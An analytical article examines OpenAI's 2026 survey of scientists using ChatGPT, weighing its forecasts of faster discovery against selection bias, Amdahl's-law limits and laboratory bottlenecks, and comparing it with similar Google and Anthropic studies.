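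Ideation would need a different design, because nobody can say in advance when an idea is finished. A study could give scientists a fixed time, such as two hours, to develop research questions with or without AI, then have specialists in their field rate the questions without knowing which ones were developed with AI. This would measure the quality of the ideas, which is probably more useful to know than how quickly scientists produce them.

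The lottery for the first places in the program gave OpenAI the basis for another experiment. Winners and losers should have been similar on average, so OpenAI could have credited any later difference in how much research they completed to the free accounts. The comparison would not isolate the effect of AI, because the losers could still use ChatGPT's free version or pay for a better one. OpenAI also had little time to make it. EconoTimes reported that eligible researchers on the waiting list would receive access before the new round opened on November 23, little more than three months after OpenAI announced the lottery. Few scientists take a project from first idea to finished paper in that time. OpenAI can't repeat the comparison with the new round's members unless it brings the lottery back.

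## Will AI bring discoveries sooner, as 98% of respondents expect?

AI has already brought discoveries sooner in mathematics. Some gain is likely in fields that depend on experiments, but the largest gains that respondents expect would require AI to shorten work done away from a computer. OpenAI's survey collected forecasts, so it can't show whether that will happen.

### A discovery ten years away

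OpenAI asked respondents to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, and to estimate how long it would take with AI. 智东西 reported the answers as time remaining and EconoTimes as time saved. Together their figures give the full distribution for the 250 people who answered:

| Time to the discovery with AI | Time saved | Share | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years or less | Seven to ten years | 21.6% | 54 |
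| Four to seven years | Three to six years | 50.4% | 126 |
| More than seven years, but less than ten | Less than three years | 25.6% | 64 |
| No sooner than without AI | None | 2.4% | 6 |

The first three rows add up to 97.6%, which OpenAI rounded to 98%. That figure includes both a chemist who thinks AI will save one year out of ten and a mathematician who expects the result next month. The first two rows add up to 72%, the share who expect to gain at least three years. Al Bayan wrote that AI could speed up discoveries by up to six years, which leaves out the 54 people who expect more.

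Respondents may have pictured very different discoveries. A chemist thinking of a catalyst that AI could help design will probably answer more hopefully than one thinking of a catalyst that has to last five years in a factory. Respondents may also have had different AI systems in mind. Someone who expects the models of the 2030s to run whole laboratories could reasonably answer "two years" and still believe that today's ChatGPT saves little time.

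In their abstract, Liao and colleagues present the result as a forecast about the *rate* of discovery, which isn't quite what respondents were asked. If AI cut the time needed for each discovery from ten years to eight, a field would eventually make 25% more discoveries per year. If AI sped up only some kinds of discovery, the rate would rise by less, but a respondent thinking of one of those kinds would give the same answer.

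### What the margin of error leaves out

If the 250 respondents were a random sample of a larger group, probably 95% to 99% of that group would expect AI to bring discoveries sooner. The range would be about 66% to 77% for discoveries at least three years sooner, and 17% to 27% for seven to ten years sooner.

These ranges account for chance variation in who was sampled, but not for selection bias, the distortion that arises when the people studied differ from those the result is meant to describe. Imagine 1,000 scientists, of whom 800 expect AI to bring discoveries sooner and 200 don't. If 10% of the optimists join OpenAI's program and answer its survey, but only 1% of the others do, there will be 80 responses from optimists and two from the others. The survey result will be that 97.6% expect a speedup, when the true figure is 80%. Surveying a million scientists in the same way would narrow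 the range around 97.6% but wouldn't correct the bias.

The differences between fields are even less reliable. 智东西 reported that 31% of respondents in mathematics and statistics expected the discovery within three years, compared with 28% in computer science and 10% in engineering, but gave no group sizes. If respondents were split evenly, with 36 in each field, 11 mathematicians and ten computer scientists would have given this answer, a difference of one person. The gap between mathematics and engineering would be slightly larger than chance usually produces.

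The order of the fields makes sense, though. Mathematicians and most computer scientists can do nearly all their research at a desk, while many engineers have to build and test things. If the pattern holds up in a larger survey, it would suggest that respondents thought about how research in their own field works, because general enthusiasm for AI wouldn't explain it.

### Faster tasks or better questions?

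According to 智东西, 52% of the 367 reasons respondents gave for their forecasts were about finishing research tasks faster, 23% were about finding more promising questions, and 14% were about exploring a wider range of questions. That 52% is about 191 reasons, so at most 85% of the 224 people who wrote an answer mentioned faster tasks, and fewer did if some people gave two such reasons.

Speeding up a task saves a project part of the time the task used to take, while a better question can save a laboratory all the time it would have spent on a dead end.

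The three groups cover 89% of the reasons, so at most 11%, or about 40, can be about more accurate results. Zhicheng Lin, the Yonsei researcher, was surprised by how little the scientists focused on quality, and these figures fit that impression. Some of the imbalance may come from the question, because people explaining a forecast about speed will naturally write about speed. But accuracy also affects speed, because a false result can mislead a field for years. An AI that caught errors early would bring some discoveries sooner.

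### How much can faster tasks shorten ten years?

Faster tasks shorten a project only to the extent that the project consists of those tasks. Suppose that AI speeds up a share *p* of the ten years by a factor of *s* and leaves the rest unchanged. The unassisted part still takes 10 × (1 − *p*) years, and the assisted part now takes 10 × *p*/*s* years. The discovery therefore takes

10 × (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) years.

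Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster component can speed up a whole machine. If *s* is 1.9, the average time ratio from OpenAI's survey, and AI speeds up half of the ten years, the discovery takes 7.6 years. That is a gain of 2.4 years, less than 72% of respondents expect. The table shows the result in years for other values:

| Share of the ten years that AI speeds up | Assisted work goes 1.9 times as fast | Assisted work goes 5 times as fast | Assisted work takes no time |
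|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8.8 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 7.6 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 75% | 6.4 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 5.3 | 2.0 | 0 |

The expectation shared by 98% of respondents looks modest in this light. At a ratio of 1.9, AI has to speed up only 21% of the ten years to save one of them, and many projects should manage that. To save three years, it has to speed up 63%. Saving seven is impossible at that ratio, because a project that AI sped up from start to finish would still take 5.3 years. Even if the assisted work took no time at all, it would have to make up at least seven of the original ten years (*p* ≥ 0.7) to save that much.

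All of this assumes the ratio of 1.9 is accurate. If respondents overestimated their speed as much as the programmers in METR's trial did, the true ratio is about 1.3, and AI could save at most 2.3 years.

The share *p* is also easy to overestimate. The plant biologist with the aphids needs 12 weeks to grow her tomatoes and expose them to the insects, then four weeks to analyze the results and write the paper. At a ratio of 1.9, AI cuts the last four weeks to about two, and the project takes about 14 weeks instead of 16. She may also use ChatGPT every day while the plants are growing, perhaps for a grant application. That saves her many hours but doesn't shorten the project. So *p* covers only the time when the project is waiting for work that AI speeds up, and it can be much smaller than the share of her working hours she spends at a computer.

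### Where the formula is too gloomy

The formula assumes that AI speeds up a project's steps without changing them, but better questions could remove some steps. Suppose the ten years consist of five two-year attempts, and only the fifth succeeds. If ChatGPT helps the laboratory choose so well that the third attempt succeeds, the discovery takes six years, even though no step is faster. If AI also speeds up half of each attempt by a factor of 1.9, the total falls to 4.6 years, well inside the range that half of the respondents expected.

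It is uncertain whether AI can help scientists choose that well. The models that Bao and colleagues tested were poor at predicting which hypotheses scientists would find more probable, and a laboratory that follows bad advice may need a sixth attempt.

Models will also improve over the ten years, which will raise *s* and probably *p*. Someone who expects this can defend a forecast of seven years or more, but that forecast is about future AI, and a respondent's experience with ChatGPT in summer 2026 offers only limited support for it.

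The formula can also overestimate the gain, because it assumes that the unassisted work takes a fixed amount of time. If every laboratory on a campus prepares its experiments twice as fast, they may all have to wait longer for the same microscope, which adds to the unassisted time. The scientists in Google's survey who reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses may already have this problem.

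### People, money and proof

Liao and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that gains in some tasks may do little for scientific progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. Their survey gives some idea of what those bottlenecks are. EconoTimes reported how often respondents, who could choose up to three constraints, named each of these:

| Constraint | Share of respondents | Can AI relax it? |
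|---|---|---|
| Limited time or staffing | 51.8% | Partly, for work at a desk |
| Limited funding | 43.8% | Hardly |
| Difficulty validating or reproducing results | 25.5% | In some fields, but it can also add to the load |

Time and staffing is the constraint that AI can ease most directly. A laboratory that can't afford a programmer may be able to manage with Codex, but Codex won't be much use to one that lacks a technician to look after its mice.

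Research teams seem to have changed how they divide work since ChatGPT's release. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* examines 117,211 *PLOS ONE* papers from 2018 to 2025 that list each author's contributions. After the release, fewer authors took part in each task than the earlier trend predicted, particularly in developing the idea, carrying out the research and writing. Each author also took on a narrower range of tasks. If AI is the cause, the same number of people may be able to run more projects.

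But these changes appeared mainly in newly formed teams. Teams whose members had all worked together before changed much less, and a laboratory midway through a ten-year project is probably such a team. The study compares this with the electrification of factories, where owners at first kept their old layouts and saw the full gains only after redesigning the buildings. If science follows the same course, much of the speedup could come late in the decade.

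AI is less able to ease limits on funding. ChatGPT can help a scientist finish a grant application in a week instead of two, but if all applicants do the same, the agency has more proposals to read and the same budget. A group that finishes its analysis early may have to wait for money to run the next experiment. EconoTimes noted that the report suggests science may need broader investment, which is unusual for research from a company that sells a time-saving product.

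AI can help validate results that a computer can check, for example by rerunning an analysis with different assumptions. Validating a laboratory result often means repeating the experiment. If AI produces more hypotheses and analyses, scientists will have more results to validate with the same equipment.

### Work away from the desk

In experimental research, *p* depends mainly on how much of the waiting happens in the laboratory or the field. Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined in *Beyond the Desk* why AI has had little part in laboratory and field work. They interviewed 12 people who do hands-on research, in their workplaces where possible, on subjects that included nuclear fusion, primate behavior and cell biology. At least five of the 12 used AI every day, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain its small role in this work.

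The interviewees described three barriers. Some of their work, such as surgery to implant sensors in rodents' brains, is too risky to expose to an AI's mistakes. Some of it takes place where AI tools are awkward to use. One biochemist has to run between incubators, centrifuges and sterile workspaces on a tight schedule to keep cells alive. Much of it also relies on skills that are hard to put into words. A physicist who makes fuel capsules for fusion experiments can tell by feel whether a capsule is right, and that knowledge isn't in any text a language model learned from.

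Robots could do some of this work, but Hou and colleagues describe the robotic arms that now handle liquids in laboratories as expensive and inflexible. Large industrial operations use them, while most academic laboratories, presumably including those in OpenAI's program, still handle liquids by hand.

AI might still save time in the laboratory without doing any physical work. A moment's inattention while making a fuel capsule can waste months of work, and several of the assistants that interviewees imagined would prevent such losses by tracking running tasks or what others in the laboratory already know. Preventing one ruined experiment a year could save more time than halving the time spent writing. However, these assistants were only ideas, and interviews with 12 people can show what kinds of barriers exist but not how common they are.

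Medicine has some of the slowest steps. In the United States, a new drug often takes 12 to 15 years from research to approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026). Trials in people take up a large part of that time, and a trial that checks patients' health two years after treatment can't finish in less than two years. If trials and approval took eight years of a 13-year project, the project would still take eight years even if all the earlier work were instant. Respondents can therefore expect a much larger gain if they count finding a promising molecule as the discovery than if they count only an approved drug.

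In an argument for optimism, Axios also says that research slows as knowledge accumulates because each generation of scientists needs longer to absorb what came before. Scientists in the program use ChatGPT most for reading. If ChatGPT shortens the years of study a newcomer needs before doing original work, that benefit wouldn't appear in a calculation about a single project.

### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

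Mathematics has moved much faster than these calculations would suggest for an experimental field. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026), an internal OpenAI system produced a proof in September 2026 for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a longstanding question about the equations for moving fluids. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 research papers with AI-created solutions, which Palazzolo, in *How OpenAI Beat Math*, expected to make mathematicians as anxious as software engineers had been for months. The papers include 372 results that solve open problems or make substantial progress on them. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), a single AI agent produced almost every one of these results from a single prompt.

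On October 26, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced three more results, on the Kakeya conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the mathematical foundations of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how small a set can be if it contains a line segment pointing in every direction. Pearl (2026) reported in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* that the new proof covers all dimensions. OpenAI's model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time computers need to solve a standard type of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the puzzle's size.

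If the survey took place during the summer pilot, it very likely came before the October releases, though perhaps not before the Navier–Stokes proof. The mathematicians' optimism was therefore probably not a reaction to those releases, and they might be more optimistic if surveyed today.

For problems like these, even a gain of close to ten years, the most optimistic answer to OpenAI's question, seems plausible. A proof consists entirely of reasoning that someone can write down, so a model can carry out every step without waiting for a delivery, a growing season or a patient. In the formula, *p* is close to 1 and *s* can be very large. The model can also check its steps as it goes, and other people or a proof-checking program can confirm the result without an experiment. The same holds for theoretical work in computer science and physics, as two of the three results of October 26 show. A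 theoretical physicist may therefore have more reason for optimism than an experimental one.

OpenAI's unreleased systems produced these results, in some cases with hardly any human involvement. The results support the forecast that AI will bring discoveries sooner, since respondents were asked about AI in general. But they didn't come from scientists working faster with the program's tools, so they don't support the most common reason respondents gave, that AI helps them finish their own tasks faster.

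Even in mathematics, people still need time to understand AI-produced proofs. OpenAI described the October 26 manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organize groups of specialists to understand them. It also gave $5 million to a Simons Foundation initiative that helps mathematicians examine AI-produced results and build on them, EconoTimes reported. AI can save nearly all of the ten years if a discovery counts as soon as somebody has proved it, but part of that time will depend on how fast people can read if it counts only once mathematicians understand the proof well enough to use its ideas.

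Biologists need experiments as well as time to read. Newsroom America also describes a project in which the company PerturbAI and Scripps Research used thousands of AI agents to analyze data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. The agents connected the effects of disrupted genes with the scientific literature and identified possible biological mechanisms. But they needed data from experiments that people had already done, and scientists still have to test the possible mechanisms in a laboratory.

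## Do the findings hold for scientists outside the program?

Some of the findings hold outside the program. Scientists who use other companies' AI also rely on it heavily for writing and spend a lot of time checking its output. But OpenAI's figures for time saved, optimism about discovery and the use of ChatGPT for research ideas are probably too high for scientists in general, because most of the steps that produced its sample favored people who like AI.

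### How scientists ended up in the study

For OpenAI to count a scientist's messages, that person had to work at an eligible university, apply for free access or join an applicant's team, get a place, and use the tools for science between August 20 and September 22. Survey respondents also had to agree to answer questions about AI. Different people dropped out at each step:

| Step | Who dropped out | Likely effect on the findings |
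|---|---|---|
| Eligible university | Scientists at teaching colleges, companies and government laboratories | Too much research use, perhaps too much writing |
| Application | Scientists who avoid AI or are content with another tool | Too much use for ideas, too much time saved, too much optimism |
| Lottery | Unlucky applicants | Almost none |
| Use of the tools | Members who never used their accounts for science | Too much use for ideas |
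| Survey | Members with little interest in a survey about AI | Too much time saved, too much optimism |

Scientists at research universities generally have more time for research than those at teaching colleges, so they have more scientific work to bring to ChatGPT. They also tend to publish more than scientists in companies, so OpenAI's 26.9% share for writing and communication could be too high for a chemist at a drug company. Requiring applicants to have a recent preprint also pushes that share up, because it selects people who have just written a paper.

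The application process probably distorted the results most. OpenAI asked applicants how they planned to use the tools, so they needed a use in mind, and scientists who refuse to work with AI had no reason to apply. 许 reports that researchers who commented on the study's limitations pointed out that all the participants were interested in using AI. That interest probably raised the three figures that news reports quote most: the 68% who used ChatGPT for research ideas, the estimate that work would take 1.9 times as long without AI, and the 98% who expect faster discovery.

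The program may have missed some keen users and included some less keen ones, though. A physicist whose grant already pays for ChatGPT Pro gains little from a free account, and a programmer who prefers a rival's coding agent may not want one. If many scientists who write software didn't apply for these reasons, OpenAI's data would understate how much scientists use AI for code. Students who joined because their supervisor invited them may also be less enthusiastic than the supervisor.

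The lottery gave enthusiasts and skeptics the same chance, so the winners should resemble the other eligible applicants, but they may differ from scientists who never applied.

The message data cover 1,819 scientists who each sent at least one scientific message, so members who didn't use their accounts for science are missing. If 2,400 people had accounts, for example, the 1,240 scientists who discussed research ideas would be 68% of those who used ChatGPT for science but only 52% of all members. Few lottery winners can have tried the tools and given up before the count began, because they had held their accounts for at most ten days by then. Members at the few institutions with access at launch had had longer to give up, at least three weeks.

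The survey results were subject to one more round of self-selection than the message counts. EconoTimes noted that respondents had opted into a survey about AI, which probably appealed most to people who think about AI a lot. It is harder to predict how self-selection affected the share who named checking as a difficulty (45%). People with a complaint may be keen to answer, but the scientists most annoyed by AI's mistakes probably never applied to the program.

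Comparisons between tasks should hold up better than the overall levels. An enthusiast may exaggerate the time saved on both software and administration, but enthusiasm alone doesn't explain why the estimate for software is so much higher. Similarly, an interest in AI doesn't explain why scientists follow up more on requests that need more expertise.

### Medicine and the social sciences

The study's seven fields exclude medicine, the social sciences and the humanities, although some medical researchers may count as biologists. Anthropic's analysis of 207,000 research sessions covers all these fields, and its web version, *How scientists use Claude* (2026), gives an idea of what the study leaves out. The fullest summary of the analysis is 박's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), written for Korean software developers.

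Medicine had the third-largest share of research sessions on Claude, at 7.7%, behind computer science and engineering. That share is still low for the number of medical researchers, and 박 connects this with the time they spend with patients. Social scientists used Claude more than expected for their number but, apart from economists, made little use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

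If ChatGPT users behave similarly, adding medicine to OpenAI's study would lower average use, and adding the social sciences would lower the share of messages about software. Medical researchers might also be less optimistic about discovery, since many of their discoveries depend on slow clinical trials.

### Google: seven hours saved and a growing backlog

Google's *AI in Science: Early Insights*, the September 2026 study by Codreanu and colleagues, combines 15 million interactions with Gemini, an inventory of specialized AI models and a survey. TechInformed reported that Google had collected the interactions from April 6 to 19 for a study of AI in every occupation. They came from the Gemini app, the AI Mode of Google's search engine, and the API, which lets other software send requests to Gemini. PPC Land reported that more than 86% of the conversational interactions had nothing to do with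 formal work; scientific work can only be a small part of the rest.

Within that part, data analysis and modeling had the largest share, at 42%, three times that of research communication. Codreanu and colleagues also found that scientific occupations make up a larger share of Gemini use than of employment, so scientists are unusually heavy users even without a special program.

The inventory covers 2,690 models built for particular scientific purposes, such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The surveyed scientists used specialized models about as much as they used coding assistants. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use language models for general analysis, code and manuscripts, and specialized models for predicting, generating and classifying data. OpenAI's message data don't include the specialized models, so if a biologist predicted 500 protein shapes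 with AlphaFold and then asked ChatGPT to polish a paragraph about them, the data would show only the writing.

Google surveyed 637 working scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. They had not applied for free AI, but they came from online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented, as Hall (2026) points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Of the respondents, 46.6% used AI intensively, 30.6% frequently, 15.5% sometimes and 7.2% rarely or never.

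Google's best-known result is that scientists save nearly seven hours a week. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that this average covers only those who reported a net saving. If one in five respondents had saved nothing, the average for all respondents would be about five and a half hours. Neither figure conflicts with OpenAI's 1.9 hours, because Google asked about the whole week and OpenAI asked about particular activities.

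Google also asked how much of the saved time people spend checking AI output. Mihai Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes. Campus Technology describes the savings as net, which suggests that respondents had already subtracted this time, but they may not have done so carefully.

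The 46% is close to the 45% of OpenAI's respondents who named checking as a difficulty only by coincidence, because one question was about hours and the other about annoyance. Still, the Google survey is good evidence that the burden of checking isn't limited to ChatGPT or to OpenAI's program. The burden may even be heavier outside the program, because OpenAI's seven fields leave out medicine. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, an interview with Codreanu, Gamble (2026) reports that scientists in health and life sciences spent the largest share of their saved time on validation.

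About 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had shifted over the past two years toward later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, and the share was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

A growing backlog matters more if the untested ideas are good. Codreanu told Gamble that the study didn't examine the quality of the hypotheses, but suspects that many are worth considering. The survey also had no comparison group of scientists who don't use AI, some of whom may have growing backlogs too, for example because they have lost funding.

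About half of the scientists said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although they mostly like using it. This supports Elisabeth Bik's worry that AI will concentrate research on familiar topics. But most respondents also said AI was broadening research agendas and making them more ambitious. Both can be true if AI makes it easier to learn about other fields but helps most with the routine parts of a project.

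### Anthropic: most use where AI already does well

Anthropic's study covers August 2 to September 30, 2026, which includes all 34 days of OpenAI's study. Lead authors Johannes Hermle, Benjamin Jones and Lukas Althoff and their colleagues analyzed 128,914 sessions on Claude's chat and office tools and 78,135 on Claude Code, all from people with individual plans. This excludes scientists who use Claude through a university contract, but nobody had to apply or prove they were academics.

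Like OpenAI, Anthropic used an AI model to label the sessions and kept only the labels. The labels came from SciNet, which Althoff helped create and which lists 7,262 research tasks in 318 subfields. 박's summary gives the classifier's accuracy, which the reports about OpenAI's study do not. Anthropic tested the classifier on 5,000 artificial transcripts whose correct labels were known. It chose the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69% of the time, or 64% excluding transcripts that contained the label's wording.

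The classifier gets three in ten tasks wrong, so its label for any single task is unreliable. It is more accurate for broad categories, because mistaking one kind of data analysis for another doesn't change the total for data analysis. The study's correlations barely changed when Anthropic kept only the sessions the classifier was confident about. However, real conversations may be messier than artificial ones, so the true error rates could be higher.

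The number of sessions in each field largely followed the number of researchers, but scientists in computational fields used Claude more than their numbers would suggest, and laboratory chemists used it less. The imbalance was much greater for Claude Code. Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers but accounted for 32.7% of Claude Code research sessions. Specialists in AI and machine learning make up 1.2% of researchers but accounted for 15.2% of these sessions.

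Anthropic also compared what researchers did with Claude with how they spend their research time, as 박 and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reported:

| Task | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
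| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideation and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

The time shares are SciNet's estimates and leave out teaching, reviewing and other duties, which by the same estimates take up 63.4% of a researcher's time. The table covers four of the study's eight categories.

The low share of sessions for ideation doesn't contradict OpenAI's 68%, which is a share of people. The share of sessions also depends on the product. In a separate sample from Claude Science, a version of Claude made for researchers, ideation accounted for 8% of sessions.

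Anthropic asked 528 scientists which activities matter most for research results. They ranked ideation first and data gathering second, but these were the two tasks in the table for which people used Claude least. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic offered several explanations: gathering data often requires physical work, ideas may come up in sessions that the classifier labels as something else, and some scientists prefer to think of their own ideas or doubt that AI is good at generating them. The respondents were mainly active AI users in the life and health sciences, so mathematicians might rank the activities differently.

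According to the website Business Science Daily, the study's main finding is that scientists use Claude most where AI already performs well, and not for the problems they consider hardest. To test this, the study used a language model to rate how well AI could do each task in theory. Tasks in the top fifth of the ratings appeared about twice as often in Claude sessions as their share of research time would suggest, and about four times as often in Claude Code sessions. People hardly used Claude for tasks in the bottom fifth, which includes most of the physical tasks.

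This is partly obvious, because a chatbot can't do physical lab work. Comparing only desk work would better show whether scientists choose tasks according to AI's abilities. The ratings also came from an AI model, which may overrate AI at tasks it knows mostly from text. But the finding is a good reason not to extend OpenAI's averages to all scientists, since those whose research is mostly physical have fewer tasks to give ChatGPT.

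Finally, Anthropic used an economic model to estimate how much AI could increase research output. In the model, current capabilities would roughly double output in statistics and computer science. If AI fully automated every non-physical step, output in those fields would rise 15- to 16-fold. The gains are smaller in biology and chemistry, where laboratory work limits them, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026).

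Hermle and colleagues present these numbers as scenarios that depend on their assumptions, not as forecasts, and the larger one depends on extreme assumptions. In the formula from the previous section, a sixteenfold gain would require AI to take over about 94% of the work and finish it instantly, with scientists no longer spending time reading, thinking or checking. The smaller scenario is close to OpenAI's 1.9 but doesn't confirm that figure, because the scenario comes from a model of two highly computational fields, while the 1.9 is an average of what scientists in many fields believed about their own work.

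### Why does data analysis lead in two studies and reading in the third?

Reading and writing come first in OpenAI's study, while data analysis comes first in Google's and Anthropic's. Before looking for a difference between the scientists, it helps to see how differently the companies counted:

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period in 2026 | August 20 to September 22 | April 6 to 19 | August 2 to September 30 |
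| Users | Academics admitted to the program | General public, narrowed to research occupations | Anyone with an individual plan |
| Unit | Messages, averaged over scientists | Interactions | Sessions |
| Largest uses | Reading 27.7%, writing 26.9% | Data analysis and modeling 42% | Data analysis 33.7% (Claude), 48.1% (Claude Code) |
| Survey respondents | 251 | 637 | 528 |

Some of the difference comes from how the companies defined their categories. OpenAI separates research software from the analysis of evidence and theory, while Google puts data analysis and modeling together. Everything other than reading and writing makes up 45.4% of the messages in OpenAI's study. If software and analysis account for just over three-fifths of that, a single category for both would also top OpenAI's list, ahead of reading.

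Reading is also easy to count as something else. The four categories in Anthropic's table cover 81% of Claude sessions, so even if the other four categories were entirely about reading, its share would be 19%, well below OpenAI's 27.7%. Anthropic gives each session a single label, so a question about a method asked during work on a dataset may be counted as data analysis.

The units matter just as much, because Anthropic counts sessions and OpenAI counts messages. If a physicist fits a curve in a session of four messages and polishes an abstract in another of 16, Anthropic would count the two tasks equally. OpenAI would count writing as 80% of the physicist's use. Tasks that take many messages will therefore look larger in OpenAI's study.

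OpenAI also gives every scientist equal weight, while Google and Anthropic count all use together, so a few people who analyze data all day can raise either company's share for data analysis. Google's count can also include automated requests, such as those from a laboratory program that uses the API to have Gemini label 10,000 records overnight. Anthropic excluded such requests from its Claude Code data.

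Anthropic's two samples show that results depend heavily on the product. Data analysis leads writing by less than two percentage points on Claude, but by more than 30 on Claude Code. Anthropic used the same categories and the same two months for both samples, so the gap must come from the tools and the people who choose them. OpenAI's sample combines ChatGPT and Codex, so its ranking would change if more of its scientists used Codex.

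The studies also sampled different people. The scientists in OpenAI's study all belong to academic teams, which depend on publications. Google's and Anthropic's samples can include company researchers, who may analyze just as much data but write fewer papers. This difference probably explains less than the categories and units do, because writing is a larger share of Claude sessions (32%) than of OpenAI's messages.

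Scientists outside the program therefore also use chatbots a great deal for writing. They probably use them widely for reading too, but reading's first place in OpenAI's ranking may depend on how the company defined and counted it.

### Scientists who never use AI

An AI company's records can't cover people who don't use its products, and the surveys by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all drew mainly on people who use AI. In Google's survey, only 7% of respondents used AI rarely or never, but the true share could be much higher if the online panels overrepresented frequent users.

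In OpenAI's sample, 68% of scientists discuss research ideas with AI. The share among all scientists would be lower because some never use AI. If those who do use it discuss ideas with it as often as the sample does, the share would be about 63% with 7% of scientists never using AI, and about 45% with a third never using it. Even these figures are probably too high, because scientists who didn't seek out a free subscription are likely to use AI less than those who did.
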